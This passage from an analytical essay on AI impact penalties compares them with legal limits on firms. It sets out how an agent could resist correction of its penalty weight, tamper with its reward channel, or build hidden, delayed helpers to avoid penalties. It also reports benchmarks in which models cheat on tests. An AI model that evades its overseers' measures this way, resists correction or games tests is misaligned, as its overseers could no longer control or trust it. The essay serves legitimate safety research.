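Overman and Bayati list three limits of the original method. The designer has to compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose λ, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will misbehave. Their alternative keeps the form of the penalty but replaces attainable values with scores from several overseers, which can be small language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a conservative default. λ changes as the agent runs.

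The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which people have labelled the ethical violations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, rated the possible actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each scoring the actions for one of harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent without a penalty and the average reward was 54. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate was 10.9 per cent and the reward 49. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate was 6.2 per cent and the reward 39.5, not far above the 35 that the agent earned by always taking the safest action. The method kept the violation rate close to its target, but it limits ethical violations and doesn't account for the agent's own power unless an overseer scores it.

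Other researchers reward an AI for the power of the people around it instead of penalising its own. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the AI favours actions that leave humans able to reach a wide range of goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this to populations, with a rule for adding up power fairly across people and over time. It contrasts its approach with impact measures such as AUP, arguing that properties like accepting correction should follow from one well-chosen objective, without a separate penalty for each.

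In an interview on his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Turner why the penalty measures what the robot can do, when a broken vase is bad because its owner has lost it. Turner replied that a big part of the reason was convenience, since a designer knows which actions a robot can take but has no such list for a person. He added that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, their loss is limited. In the warehouse, though, the master key raises the robot's score on every goal whether or not anyone else is locked out, so the formula gives the same penalty in both cases. Measuring human power would distinguish them, but it would require a good model of human behaviour.

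*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designer has put an astronomical amount of information into that reward. It recommends limiting what the agent can do. A task reward with an AUP penalty is still an imperfect reward, so the argument, if correct, applies to it too.

### Whether the agent would repeal its own penalty

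A firm under a legal cap still wants profit as much as before, and the cap is an obstacle. If repeal would raise its profit from 10 to 12, it should be willing to spend up to 2 on lobbying. Not every firm acts on this incentive. The largest American banks seem not to have challenged the ten per cent limit while they could grow in other ways.

By contrast, an agent that maximises R_AUP has the penalty as part of its objective. Suppose λ is 3 and the warehouse robot could delete the penalty from its software before setting out. It would then take route B. But it decides whether to delete the penalty using its current score, which is 9.6 for route B and 9.7 for route A. Deletion would lower that score by 0.1, so the robot leaves the penalty in place. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a formal agent with this property. The incentive to preserve the reward function emerges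 without anyone adding it, although the agent may rewrite the function into an equivalent one.

The argument holds only if the agent judges the future by its present reward function. Some agents may instead maximise whatever number their reward channel will deliver. Nayebi considers an action called REWIRE, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. In the warehouse, that would be more than 24 at every step. An agent that maximises the delivered number will choose REWIRE, which removes both the task reward and the penalty from all later steps. The penalty for choosing REWIRE may be close to zero unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on the reward channel. Nayebi uses this action to prove that no agent maximising a single stream of reward can meet every standard criterion for accepting correction in all environments of this kind.

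Even where the argument holds, the agent has as much reason to keep a bad penalty as a good one. Suppose the designers first set λ at 2, see the robot collecting master keys and decide to raise it to 3. The robot's present score is 10.4 for route B and 9.8 for route A, so a change that made it switch to A would lower that score by 0.6 on every delivery. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the correction, and the method relies on such corrections. AUP gives some protection, because hiding from the engineers would change what the robot can attain and so incur a penalty, but declining a software update might change very little. A firm may also oppose a stricter legal cap, but it can be outvoted.

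An agent that has a reason to keep the penalty may still have no reason to respect its purpose. It can look for ways to gain power that the formula doesn't penalize, such as building a helper whose power doesn't count as the agent's.

Pressure to repeal also comes from the company that runs the agent. Turner told AXRP that even if researchers could build a reliable knob for how much impact an AI may have, competition would push firms to turn it up a little further, and he expected somebody to turn it too far. The robot in the example has nothing to gain from a lower λ, but its owner would get 12 per delivery instead of 10. The penalty removes the agent's reason to lobby for a looser limit, but the owner may still push for one, and its engineers can lower λ without a legislature's approval.

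### What takes the place of detection

For a single decision, an internal penalty needs no detection, because the agent calculates it before acting, whether or not anyone is watching. But the calculation relies on the agent's own predictions, and on a comparison and a list of goals that somebody chose. An error in any of these has much the same effect as a failure to detect an offence.

The comparison with doing nothing is the hardest to get right. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats the example of a self-driving car that is approaching a bend and will crash if it does nothing. Suppose the car could attain a total of 0.5 on its auxiliary goals after crashing and 5 after steering round the bend. Steering changes the total by 4.5, and dividing by a scale of 0.5 gives a penalty of 9λ for staying on the road. The same arithmetic makes an agent in the Correction grid accept shutdown.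 The formula does not distinguish an engineer's decision to switch the machine off from an accident the machine ought to prevent.

Filan raised a milder case with Turner. A robot opens the front door to leave a house, and if the door stays open, the wind will wreck the room. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing includes the damage, so closing the door counts as a change and the robot scores better by leaving it open. Comparing with a world where the robot had never acted would fix this, but it would bring back the vase problem in a worse form. A machine that had cured cancer might then have a reason to kill as many people as the disease would have. Turner said he did not yet know of a clean way to separate the effects a robot should undo from those it should leave. Some environments also have no action that amounts to doing nothing.

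The choice of auxiliary goals matters, though less than one might expect. In SafeLife, a second version of AUP used a random projection of the screen as its auxiliary reward, without a trained network. It matched full AUP's reward in the task with randomly appearing cells and cut side effects by 48 per cent, but did little in the other three tasks. Researchers could learn this only by running the experiment and counting green cells, which is a form of detection before deployment. Naiff and Goel note that their account assumes the agent will not cheat by tampering with the world model it uses to make predictions.

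In Overman and Bayati's version, detection returns openly. After each step the system observes a loss, ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a clean step, and adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. In Overman and Bayati's game, η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, so a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps therefore cancel one violation. A violation that nobody notices counts as a clean step and makes the agent less cautious. A regulator who adjusts fines according to recorded offences has the same problem. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee survives random errors in the observed losses and limited delays. They also acknowledge that in many real settings the true labels arrive rarely or come from a fallible judge, and that the method is a poor fit for extremely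 rare catastrophes.

A designer who prefers not to learn from violations can start with λ very high and lower it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest. This works well in the warehouse. The robot stands still until λ falls below 100, then starts using route A. The designer can stop there, far above 2.86, where the robot would start taking the key. Without route A, the robot would stand still until λ fell below 15, and its first useful action would be to take the key.

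The designer has to make all of these corrections. When the deposit limit let JPMorgan buy First Republic, senators, advocacy groups and a former regulator could see the official share and argue about it, and the House later voted to change the rule. An AUP agent's auxiliary goals and baseline are in its developer's code. An outsider who suspects they are wrong has no figure to dispute unless the developer publishes one, and can't appeal to anyone unless a law creates a body to hear the appeal.

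## Helpers and copies that the penalty does not count

The AUP penalty depends on how well one particular agent could pursue its auxiliary goals. If that agent builds a subagent, a second machine that works towards the same task, the subagent's abilities affect the penalty only if they change what the first agent could attain. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, worked out the consequences in a series of forum posts. According to Naiff and Goel's summary, he concluded that a penalty on losing abilities still works when an agent can build subagents, but that an agent can use a subagent to get round a penalty on gaining abilities.

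### A grid with two buttons

Armstrong's agent, A, moves around a grid one square per turn. It earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button. The single auxiliary goal is to press a red button. A never has to press it, but the penalty depends on how quickly A could. Suppose each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. A starts eight moves from the red button, so its value for that goal is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

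In the simplest version, the formula compares A's present value with its value in a world where A had never acted, and penalises only gains. Nothing in this grid moves unless A moves it, so the baseline stays at 0.66 and A is penalised whenever it is fewer than eight moves from the red button. The direct corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one. A winding corridor stays far enough from the red button to avoid the penalty, but takes 28 turns. It ends at a one-way door beside the blue button. A robot that has gone through the door can't return to the red button, so A isn't penalised there either.

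Three loose parts lie next to A, which can assemble them into a helper with the same abilities as itself. Suppose this takes five turns.

| What A does | Turns until a robot presses blue | Reward | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks the direct corridor | About 9 | 0.63 | On every turn near the red button |
| Walks the winding corridor | 28 | 0.24 | None |
| Builds a helper, which walks the direct corridor | 14 | 0.49 | None |

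With a heavy penalty, A's best choice is to build the helper, as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns.

The last row has no penalty because the formula measures A's abilities, not the helper's. The helper passes right beside the red button and could press it in one move, which would be worth 0.95. But the formula uses the best total A could attain if A switched to the red-button goal, and that is still 0.66 because A is still at its starting point, eight moves away.

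This works only if the helper ignores orders. If A could shout "go south" and the helper obeyed, shouting would be A's quickest way to press the red button. Its value would rise to 0.95, and A would be penalized for the increase. A therefore has to give up control of the helper, but it doesn't need that control because the helper's program already leads to the blue button.

A half-built helper that A could still reprogram would also add to A's power. So A writes the program first, makes it permanent and attaches the legs last. The program instructs the helper to leave A's best result unchanged if A heads for the red button as fast as it can. A never heads for the button this way, but the instruction keeps the calculated value at its baseline during construction.

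The helper still can't step on the red button itself, because A could then collect that reward just by waiting, and its value would climb towards 1. The limit on what A is able to do has become a weaker limit on what the two robots actually do.

The penalty can even give A a reason to build the helper. Without the one-way door, the last squares of the winding corridor are between four and seven moves from the red button, and the penalties on them add up to 0.37. At a penalty weight of 1, that total is more than the 0.24 A earns by walking that way, while the helper still adds no penalty.

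Nothing dangerous happens near the red button in this grid. In an earlier version, Armstrong placed alcoves along a corridor. Any robot that entered one permanently gained the power to teleport, and the red button could be reached only by teleporting. A strong penalty kept A exactly two moves from the nearest alcove, so it zigzagged towards its goal. But A could also build a helper and stand still while the helper walked into an alcove and teleported to the blue button.

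### Standing still costs nothing

AUP's own baseline is one step of doing nothing, which Turner and colleagues chose partly so that an agent that does not act receives no penalty. Once a helper is running, this baseline exempts everything the helper does, even pressing the red button. A stands still, so the formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing, and the difference is zero.

A could still incur a penalty only during the turns it spends building the helper. It avoids this by having the helper wait two turns after activation, so that A's own quickest route to the red button stays the same. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that under the stepwise inaction baseline, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure. In that case m, the share of the power gain that the penalty measures, is zero.

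Simulating several steps ahead, as Turner and colleagues proposed for the off-switch, is only a partial remedy. The simulation has to assume how A will behave. If A actually behaves differently, the helper can watch A and restrain itself only when A does what the simulation assumes. If the simulation assumes that A stands still, and A does stand still, the helper can't tell the simulation from what is actually happening. From then on, the comparison works much like one with a world where A had never acted, and the helper is under the weaker restriction described above.

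### Why the penalty on losses survives

Naiff and Goel call measures like AUP indexical, meaning that they refer to a particular agent, as the word "I" refers to a particular speaker. A short inequality explains why a helper defeats one half of such a measure and not the other. Let B be the baseline value, V_A the best agent A can do on the auxiliary goal given the helper's fixed program, and V_pair the best the two could do if both pursued that goal. V_pair is at least as large as V_A, because the helper could always follow its program while A acted as it would have anyway.

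A penalty on losses counts max(0, B − V_A). Because V_pair is at least V_A, the pair's loss can't be larger than the loss counted. A penalty on gains counts max(0, V_A − B), and the pair's gain can be much larger than that. With the helper beside the red button, B and V_A are both 0.66 and V_pair is 0.95, so the pair has gained 0.29 and the penalty counts none of it.

Armstrong illustrates the penalty on losses with a grid where the helper has no legs and A, 15 moves from the red button, would have to give up its own. A's value would then drop from 0.46 to 0, and A would be penalised for the whole loss. It can avoid this by building a helper that obeys it, since anything A can order counts as something A can attain. So a penalty on losses favours obedient helpers, while a penalty on gains favours independent ones. AUP penalises both gains and losses, but Armstrong found a helper that avoids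 both penalties by obeying slowly. In a grid with a baseline of eight moves, this helper has the only pair of legs, stays within eight squares of the red button and takes exactly eight turns to reach it when A gives the order.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) also predicts that, where resources are limited and the future is uncertain, an agent whose penalty preserves its abilities will build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect. But the agent won't necessarily stop them early. In a car-factory example from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the agent may build a second assembly line run by a subagent that responds to a stop signal. The agent sends that signal only after people have pressed its own stop button, so the second line makes ten more unwanted petrol cars in the next time step.

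Relative reachability, the rival measure from Turner and colleagues' experiments, penalises only losses, so the inequality protects it when the baseline is a world where the agent never acted. That protection may not help much because, as Naiff and Goel point out, a very powerful agent can do drastic things and still keep its ability to reach other states.

Another option is to measure the world and leave the agent out of the formula. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein do this in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017). They subtract a penalty for any important change to the world, and put an upper bound on the task reward so that a huge gain can't justify a huge change. One of their measures, twenty billion questions, compares a very long list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, with what they would have been if nobody had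 switched the AI on. A change counts the same whether the AI or its helper caused it.

| What the formula penalises | Baseline: the agent never acted | Baseline: the agent does nothing for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world | Helper makes no difference | Helper defeats it |
| The agent's losses of ability | Helper makes no difference | Helper defeats it |
| The agent's gains of ability | Helper mostly defeats it | Helper defeats it |

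Although the middle column looks better, its comparison with a world where the agent never acted gave an agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. If the penalty measures the world, Armstrong expects that a list of facts long enough to catch every expansion of the AI's power would probably keep it from doing anything at all. A measure of change also doesn't limit power that the AI holds but doesn't use.

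A designer might try adding the helper's abilities to A's. The formula would then need a way to recognise a helper, and Armstrong's example of a boulder shows why that is hard. A could start a boulder rolling past the red button towards the blue one. Neither the boulder nor the helper can turn south, the boulder because of its momentum and the helper because of its program. A formula that counts what the helper "could" do needs some reason to treat them differently.

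A may not need a helper. If it could lock its own joints so that it couldn't turn while walking, it could take the direct corridor itself, because it would be unable to reach the red button at any point on the way. In Armstrong's view, the general problem is that an agent can lower its measured power by restricting its own future actions and still get what it wants, and the helper is a clear example of this.

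These constructions are theoretical and assume that A can write any program and predict the penalty exactly. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to hold many values steady at once. Armstrong thinks an agent under AUP could probably manage this and would mostly neutralise the penalty. That seems reasonable for a very capable agent, because the helper only has to bring the penalty below what A would incur by doing the job itself.

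### Turner's reply

Turner accepted that an intelligent enough agent could game the formula, and proposed using the agent's own task reward, R, as the auxiliary goal. He argued that an agent gains power in order to get more of its own reward, so the penalty should apply when it becomes better able to get that reward.

His defence against helpers relies on another inequality. V*_R(s) is the most R the agent could collect from state s, and V*_R_AUP(s) is the most penalised reward it could collect from there. Since the penalty is never negative, any course of action earns at least as much R as penalised reward. It follows that

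V*_R(s) ≥ V*_R_AUP(s) for every state s.

If the penalty keeps the left side low, the right side must stay low too. With a red button as the auxiliary goal, a helper could hold A's value steady without interfering with A's real task, but with R as the auxiliary goal, holding the value down would also limit A's ability to do its task.

Turner's final version penalises only increases in power and ignores reward that the agent collects immediately. In the Correction grid, an agent with this penalty left its off-switch alone at any λ above 0.125 and was no longer penalised for finishing its task.

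The inequality is correct, but it doesn't rule out unpenalized gains through a helper. In Armstrong's grid, the blue button would now supply both the task reward and the auxiliary goal. Each step A takes towards the button makes A better able to press it, so A is penalized. A helper assembled next to A starts from about the same distance, so switching it on doesn't let A get the button pressed any sooner. A then stands still while the helper moves. V*_R rises with each step the helper takes, but the penalty is zero because A is already doing nothing, and V*_R would have risen just as much under that baseline. V*_R_AUP can therefore rise as well.

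Armstrong's way to hide a helper that can do more than its builder is to delay it, since switching it on would otherwise raise V*_R at once. Suppose A can't reach the blue button without a helper, which takes five turns to build and then nine turns to walk there. A programs the helper to wait one turn if it is ready on time, and to leave immediately if A has paused for a turn during construction. The helper presses the button on turn 15 in both cases, so a turn of building gives A no advantage over a turn of doing nothing, and A incurs no penalty. The delay reduces A's reward from 0.49 to 0.46. Turner acknowledged that none of his other improvements had fixed this problem, though he did not think it doomed the method.

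Using the agent's own reward causes problems even when there are no helpers. Turner's final version divides the increase in V*_R by what the agent would lose from one idle turn. In the grid, this gives each step towards the blue button except the last a penalty of about λ. A walks there only if λ is below roughly a tenth, and otherwise stands still. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, made this objection in general terms, expecting such an agent either to do nothing or simply to maximise its reward, depending on λ.

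Krakovna also objected that the new penalty ignores side effects. If an AI's task is to design new viruses, the penalty would apply when it reads biology textbooks, because they make it better at its task, but not when it lets a virus escape and cause a pandemic, because that doesn't help it design more. Turner agreed that his version is unsuitable for environments like SafeLife. He had designed it for a superintelligent agent, where he thought the main danger was power-seeking.

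Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, doubted that anyone can pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner replied with an example in which a factory owner tells a manager to make a lot of paperclips, but threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah said he understood the instruction only because it named the forbidden acts, and he still wouldn't know whether repairs or longer working hours were allowed. The example also depends on an owner who inspects the factory and can fire the manager, so the limit on the manager is an external cap.

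### Human fronts and machine copies

People also get round legal limits on what one person may own by putting assets in the name of a relative or an employee. Lawmakers anticipate some of this, so the ten per cent deposit limit counts the deposits of a bank's affiliates. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) lists the equivalents for an AI, which might get round its restrictions by micromanaging people or building its own proxies.

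Using a front is risky because he usually wants payment, may keep the assets, and may testify about the arrangement. A court can also fine or imprison him. A copy of an AI system shares the original's goal, so it needs no payment and has little reason to defect. The original can also delete the copy afterwards. Because the copy has no legal personhood, a court has to look for whoever runs it.

Some copies are also easy to make. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a free program that sends requests to a language model. Copying the files copies the agent, though the copy still depends on outside resources. Copying the model itself is much harder. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic found in October 2026 that small models could carry out the many steps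 of copying themselves onto poorly secured household devices but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

Armstrong's argument depends on few of these differences. Suppose the helper in the grid reaches the blue button with probability q and otherwise runs off. A's expected reward is then 0.49q, which is better than the winding corridor's 0.24 whenever q is above about 0.49. So the helper can defect half the time and still be worth building. A could also give a perfectly reliable helper half the reward and still do better than in the corridor. Building the helper can take time too, as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns. The penalty formula doesn't include whether A can delete the helper or whether the helper would testify, though both matter to an outside investigator.

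The argument does need a helper that will pursue A's goal without taking orders. A front who follows instructions is like the obedient helper, and AUP counts him in principle, because A can attain anything it can order him to bring about. The same is true of people whom an AI micromanages. Human owners seldom trust a front enough to give up all control, so they keep a secret agreement or access to the bank account, which investigators can find. But an agent that writes its helper's program can leave the helper to act without further orders. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could instead convince a person to do what it wants. If that person then acted without further instructions, the agent would avoid the penalty as well as it would with a machine, although the person might later change his mind.

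An outside institution can count helpers that the formula misses. A regulator could add up all the computing power that one developer's systems use, without having to work out which copy controls which. Officials could also settle doubtful cases as they arise, whereas the designer of an internal penalty has to settle them in advance.

Nayebi separately requires that any subagent or successor itself obey shutdown commands. He claims a bound on how often agents that create other agents will break his safety rules, even when they have learned those rules imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, once an attacker has modified it, will ever break the rules, but an efficient check is possible over a limited number of steps. A designer could therefore certify a helper for a fixed period, but someone would have to check it again when the period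 ended.

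## Stronger optimisation against a fixed measure

Armstrong's agent evades its penalty because it can predict the formula exactly and write any program. Agents in experiments search far less thoroughly, and a penalty on measured power can work well against them. Researchers have tried this on MACHIAVELLI, the set of text games that Overman and Bayati used. Pan and colleagues published the set in 2023. It contains 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes, with annotations for power and ethical violations.

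### Power scores in text games

The benchmark defines power as the ability to influence the state of the world and counts four kinds: physical energy (in watts), money, influence over other characters' well-being, and social influence. To score an agent, researchers total each kind over a playthrough, add the four totals, and average the sums over several playthroughs. Because this adds watts to money and influence, the result depends on how the designers scaled each one. Researchers then express the average relative to that of an agent that chooses at random, which scores 100.

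In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) reran the main agents on ten of the benchmark's 30 test games. Their basic agent learned by trial and error to collect game points, with 50,000 training steps per game. They compared it with a version that has what Pan and colleagues called an artificial conscience. A language model predicts how immoral, harmful or power-seeking each action is. If a prediction exceeds a threshold, the training procedure subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the value the agent assigns to that action. Unlike the AUP penalty, this one applies only above a threshold, but the agent can still take a penalised action if it brings enough points.

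Mujtaba and colleagues also tested their own method, which leaves the trained agent unchanged. While the agent plays, separate classifiers predict the labels on each action, and the method combines these predictions with the agent's preferences. Finally, they had a language model, Llama 2, play the games with and without an instruction to behave ethically.

| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
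|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Trained for points with a conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Trained for points, mixed half and half with classifiers | 15.6% | 96 | 100 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| Language model told to be ethical | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |

The conscience removed about nine tenths of the power that the basic agent had gained over random play, and it reduced the agent's points by only 7 per cent. This is a good result for a power penalty. The power scores come from the benchmark's annotations, not the conscience's predictions, so the predictions must have tracked the annotations fairly well while the agent was optimising against the predictions.

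Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) report in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that, in the original results, Pan and colleagues' conscience improved behaviour in ten categories of harm but made deception, betrayal and trespassing worse. The model behind the conscience had learned from everyday scenarios that people labelled by intuition, and those labels did not clearly mark white lies or omissions as wrong. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest this may explain the result, though they had no access to the data. In the 2025 rerun, the conscience reduced deception too, so the failure may depend on the games.

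A penalty on one kind of conduct can also push an agent towards another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that, among the agents they steered, power-seeking, killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall together, while deception and spying moved the other way. They suggest that lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. A designer who looked only at the power score would see a switch to lying as purely an improvement.

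The steering could also be reversed. When Mujtaba and colleagues set their classifiers to favour violations, the agent with a conscience came close to the basic agent's levels of deception, killing and intended harm. So whoever runs such an agent can undo much of its training without retraining it.

### The over-optimisation curve

A MACHIAVELLI scene offers about five actions, so an agent has little room to search for one that the conscience misjudges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens under much stronger optimisation. They studied reward models, neural networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, using it as a proxy for human judgment. Over-optimisation means optimising for such a proxy so strongly that what it was meant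 to measure gets worse.

Detecting that point would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the trained model, π, and the model they started from, π₀:

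KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum runs over all possible answers *y*, π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer *y*, and the logarithm is natural. If the trained model always gives an answer that the original gave once in a hundred attempts, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues used its square root, d. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

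R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where the starting model scores zero, α governs the early gains and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors eat into them.

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at about 5 when log d = α/β − 1 = 3, or d ≈ 20. It returns to zero when log d = α/β = 4, or d ≈ 55.

| d | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 5.0 |
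| 40 | 3.1 |
| 55 | About 0 |
| 70 | −4.3 |

At d = 55 the model has lost all its gains, and beyond that it is worse than when training began. In the experiments the proxy score kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, so a developer watching only that score would have seen steady progress.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. In the example, reducing β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and raises its height from 5 to about 11. The size of the model being trained mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, though these were the only two sizes tested.

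*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve also fits methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. But Gao and colleagues, whose models could not deliberately manipulate the proxy, warned against extrapolating to models that can.

### From reward proxies to power penalties

Gao and colleagues tested proxies for reward, not a power penalty. Applying their curve to a power penalty is an inference. It rests on a shared mechanism, since in both cases a thorough search is more likely to find the places where the measure is wrong.

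Suppose an agent has many possible plans, each of which would bring it 300 units of real power and a task reward of 100. The penalty formula measures only a share, m, of each plan's gain in power, and m is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. At a penalty weight of 1, a plan's reward exceeds its penalty if m is below one third. At a weight of 10, m must be below one thirtieth.

| Plans the agent considers | Chance that at least one pays, λ = 1 | Chance that at least one pays, λ = 10 |
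|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | 29% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 97% |

The heavier weight gives good protection when the agent considers one plan but almost none when it considers a hundred. The formula is the same throughout the table, so the measurement gap that matters in practice grows as the agent considers more plans.

A power penalty may also not follow Gao and colleagues' curve in detail. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data. The AUP penalty is a formula with no training data, and its known errors come from delayed effects and helpers. A proxy reward can also keep climbing, whereas a penalty can't fall below zero, so an agent that games it avoids at most the penalty it would otherwise have incurred. The real power the agent gains has no such limit. The inference is most secure for something like the artificial conscience,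 which is also a trained model that predicts human labels.

### Whether more capable models exploit measures more

Both sets of experiments are now old. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, and the MACHIAVELLI agents were small networks trained on one game at a time. Most of the newer evidence comes from programming, where automated tests serve as the measure, and the results are mixed.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in two programming benchmarks to contradict the written specification. They told each model to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by cheating. On the harder benchmark, more capable models generally cheated more. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54 per cent of tasks when a contradictory test was added alongside the original, and on 76 per cent when a single expected value was wrong. Anthropic's Claude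 models showed the reverse pattern, with the newer Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheating less than Sonnet 3.7.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database, and visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together. Nearly every agent passed almost all of the visible tests, but models with higher general ability did better on the hidden ones. No model entirely closed the gap between its visible and hidden test scores. This gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because an honest attempt that fails to connect the features also produces one. Some cases were clearer, such as an agent's "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

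The two benchmarks' results may differ because SpecBench has an honest way to get full marks, which a better programmer is more likely to find, while every way to pass ImpossibleBench is a cheat. A power penalty is more like ImpossibleBench whenever an agent needs real power to do its task well, because the agent can then combine a high reward with a low penalty only if the formula misses some of that power. If that comparison is right, SpecBench's encouraging trend is a poor guide to capable agents' behaviour under a power penalty.

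Zhao and colleagues also varied the amount of search while keeping the model the same. Longer search did not reliably narrow the gap and often made the worst cases worse. With Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the largest gap came from a strategy that always kept the program with the best visible score. So a better model and a longer search both make an agent more effective, but they had different effects on how reliable the visible score was.

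Studies of model size also give mixed results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the reward at a rate of 8 per cent, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so at 45 to 50 per cent. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), increasing model size to 32 billion parameters reduced exploitation, but the rate was still 11.9 per cent with the best combination of reward and training data. Perhaps the smallest models can't find an exploit and the largest need one less often, but this is a guess because the two studies used different tasks.

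Training appears to matter at least as much as size. In the tool-use tasks of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never exploited the measure and still completed 86 and 88.5 per cent of the tasks, respectively. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning, had an exploit rate of 13.9 per cent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, notes that the rate was 0.6 per cent for the related DeepSeek-V3, which did not have that training, but draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale.

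*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that exploitation gets worse as models get smarter. It argues that designers compress many human values into one score, that very different behaviours then earn the same score, and that strong optimisation finds whichever is easiest to produce. This account of optimisation is plausible, but the Claude results are hard to reconcile with the idea that exploitation simply rises with capability. Those results are also limited evidence of safety, because *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

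### Measures that a court can reread

People and firms also search for gaps in legal wording. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer created a company and dissolved it within days so that she could receive valuable shares under a provision for corporate reorganisations and pay less tax. She had followed the steps the statute described, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her because the transaction had no business purpose and was not what Congress had meant by a reorganisation.

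A penalty formula has no equivalent of that ruling. If an agent satisfies the formula in a way the designer would have rejected, it still earns the score, and training reinforces what it did. In the tax case, one scheme led to a judgment that warned every other taxpayer, but an agent in training may test thousands of schemes against the same formula before anyone looks at the results.

Courts can reinterpret some rules more easily than others. A judge can read a word like "reorganisation" in light of its purpose, but could hardly interpret a ten per cent limit on acquisitions as a limit on growth. That change would take an amendment, and the House's attempt to narrow the failing-bank exception had still not become law three years after the First Republic sale. Judges also tend to read criminal statutes narrowly, so that people can know in advance what is forbidden. A new criminal law normally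 can't punish what someone did before it passed, so the first person to find a loophole may keep the gain.

An AI agent has no comparable claim to fair warning, so its designer may change the formula overnight and apply it to past behaviour. This gives an internal penalty an advantage over law, but only once someone has noticed the loophole. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors and found that they caught 86 to 89 per cent of cheating on the simpler programming tasks but only 42 to 65 per cent on the harder ones.

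The agent can sometimes report the fault. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag an impossible task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Cheating also depended heavily on the instructions. On the simpler tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when instructed to pass all the tests, and 1 per cent when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. Self-reporting differs considerably from review by a court, because it depends on the agent's willingness to report a loophole it could have used.

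### Retraining the measure and limiting the search

A defender of internal penalties can reply that developers do not have to keep the measure fixed. They can collect new judgments and retrain it, much as a legislature amends a statute, and they can stop optimising before the measure fails.

Gao and colleagues worked out what retraining should achieve under favourable assumptions. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new proxy for each, the final gold score is

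R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

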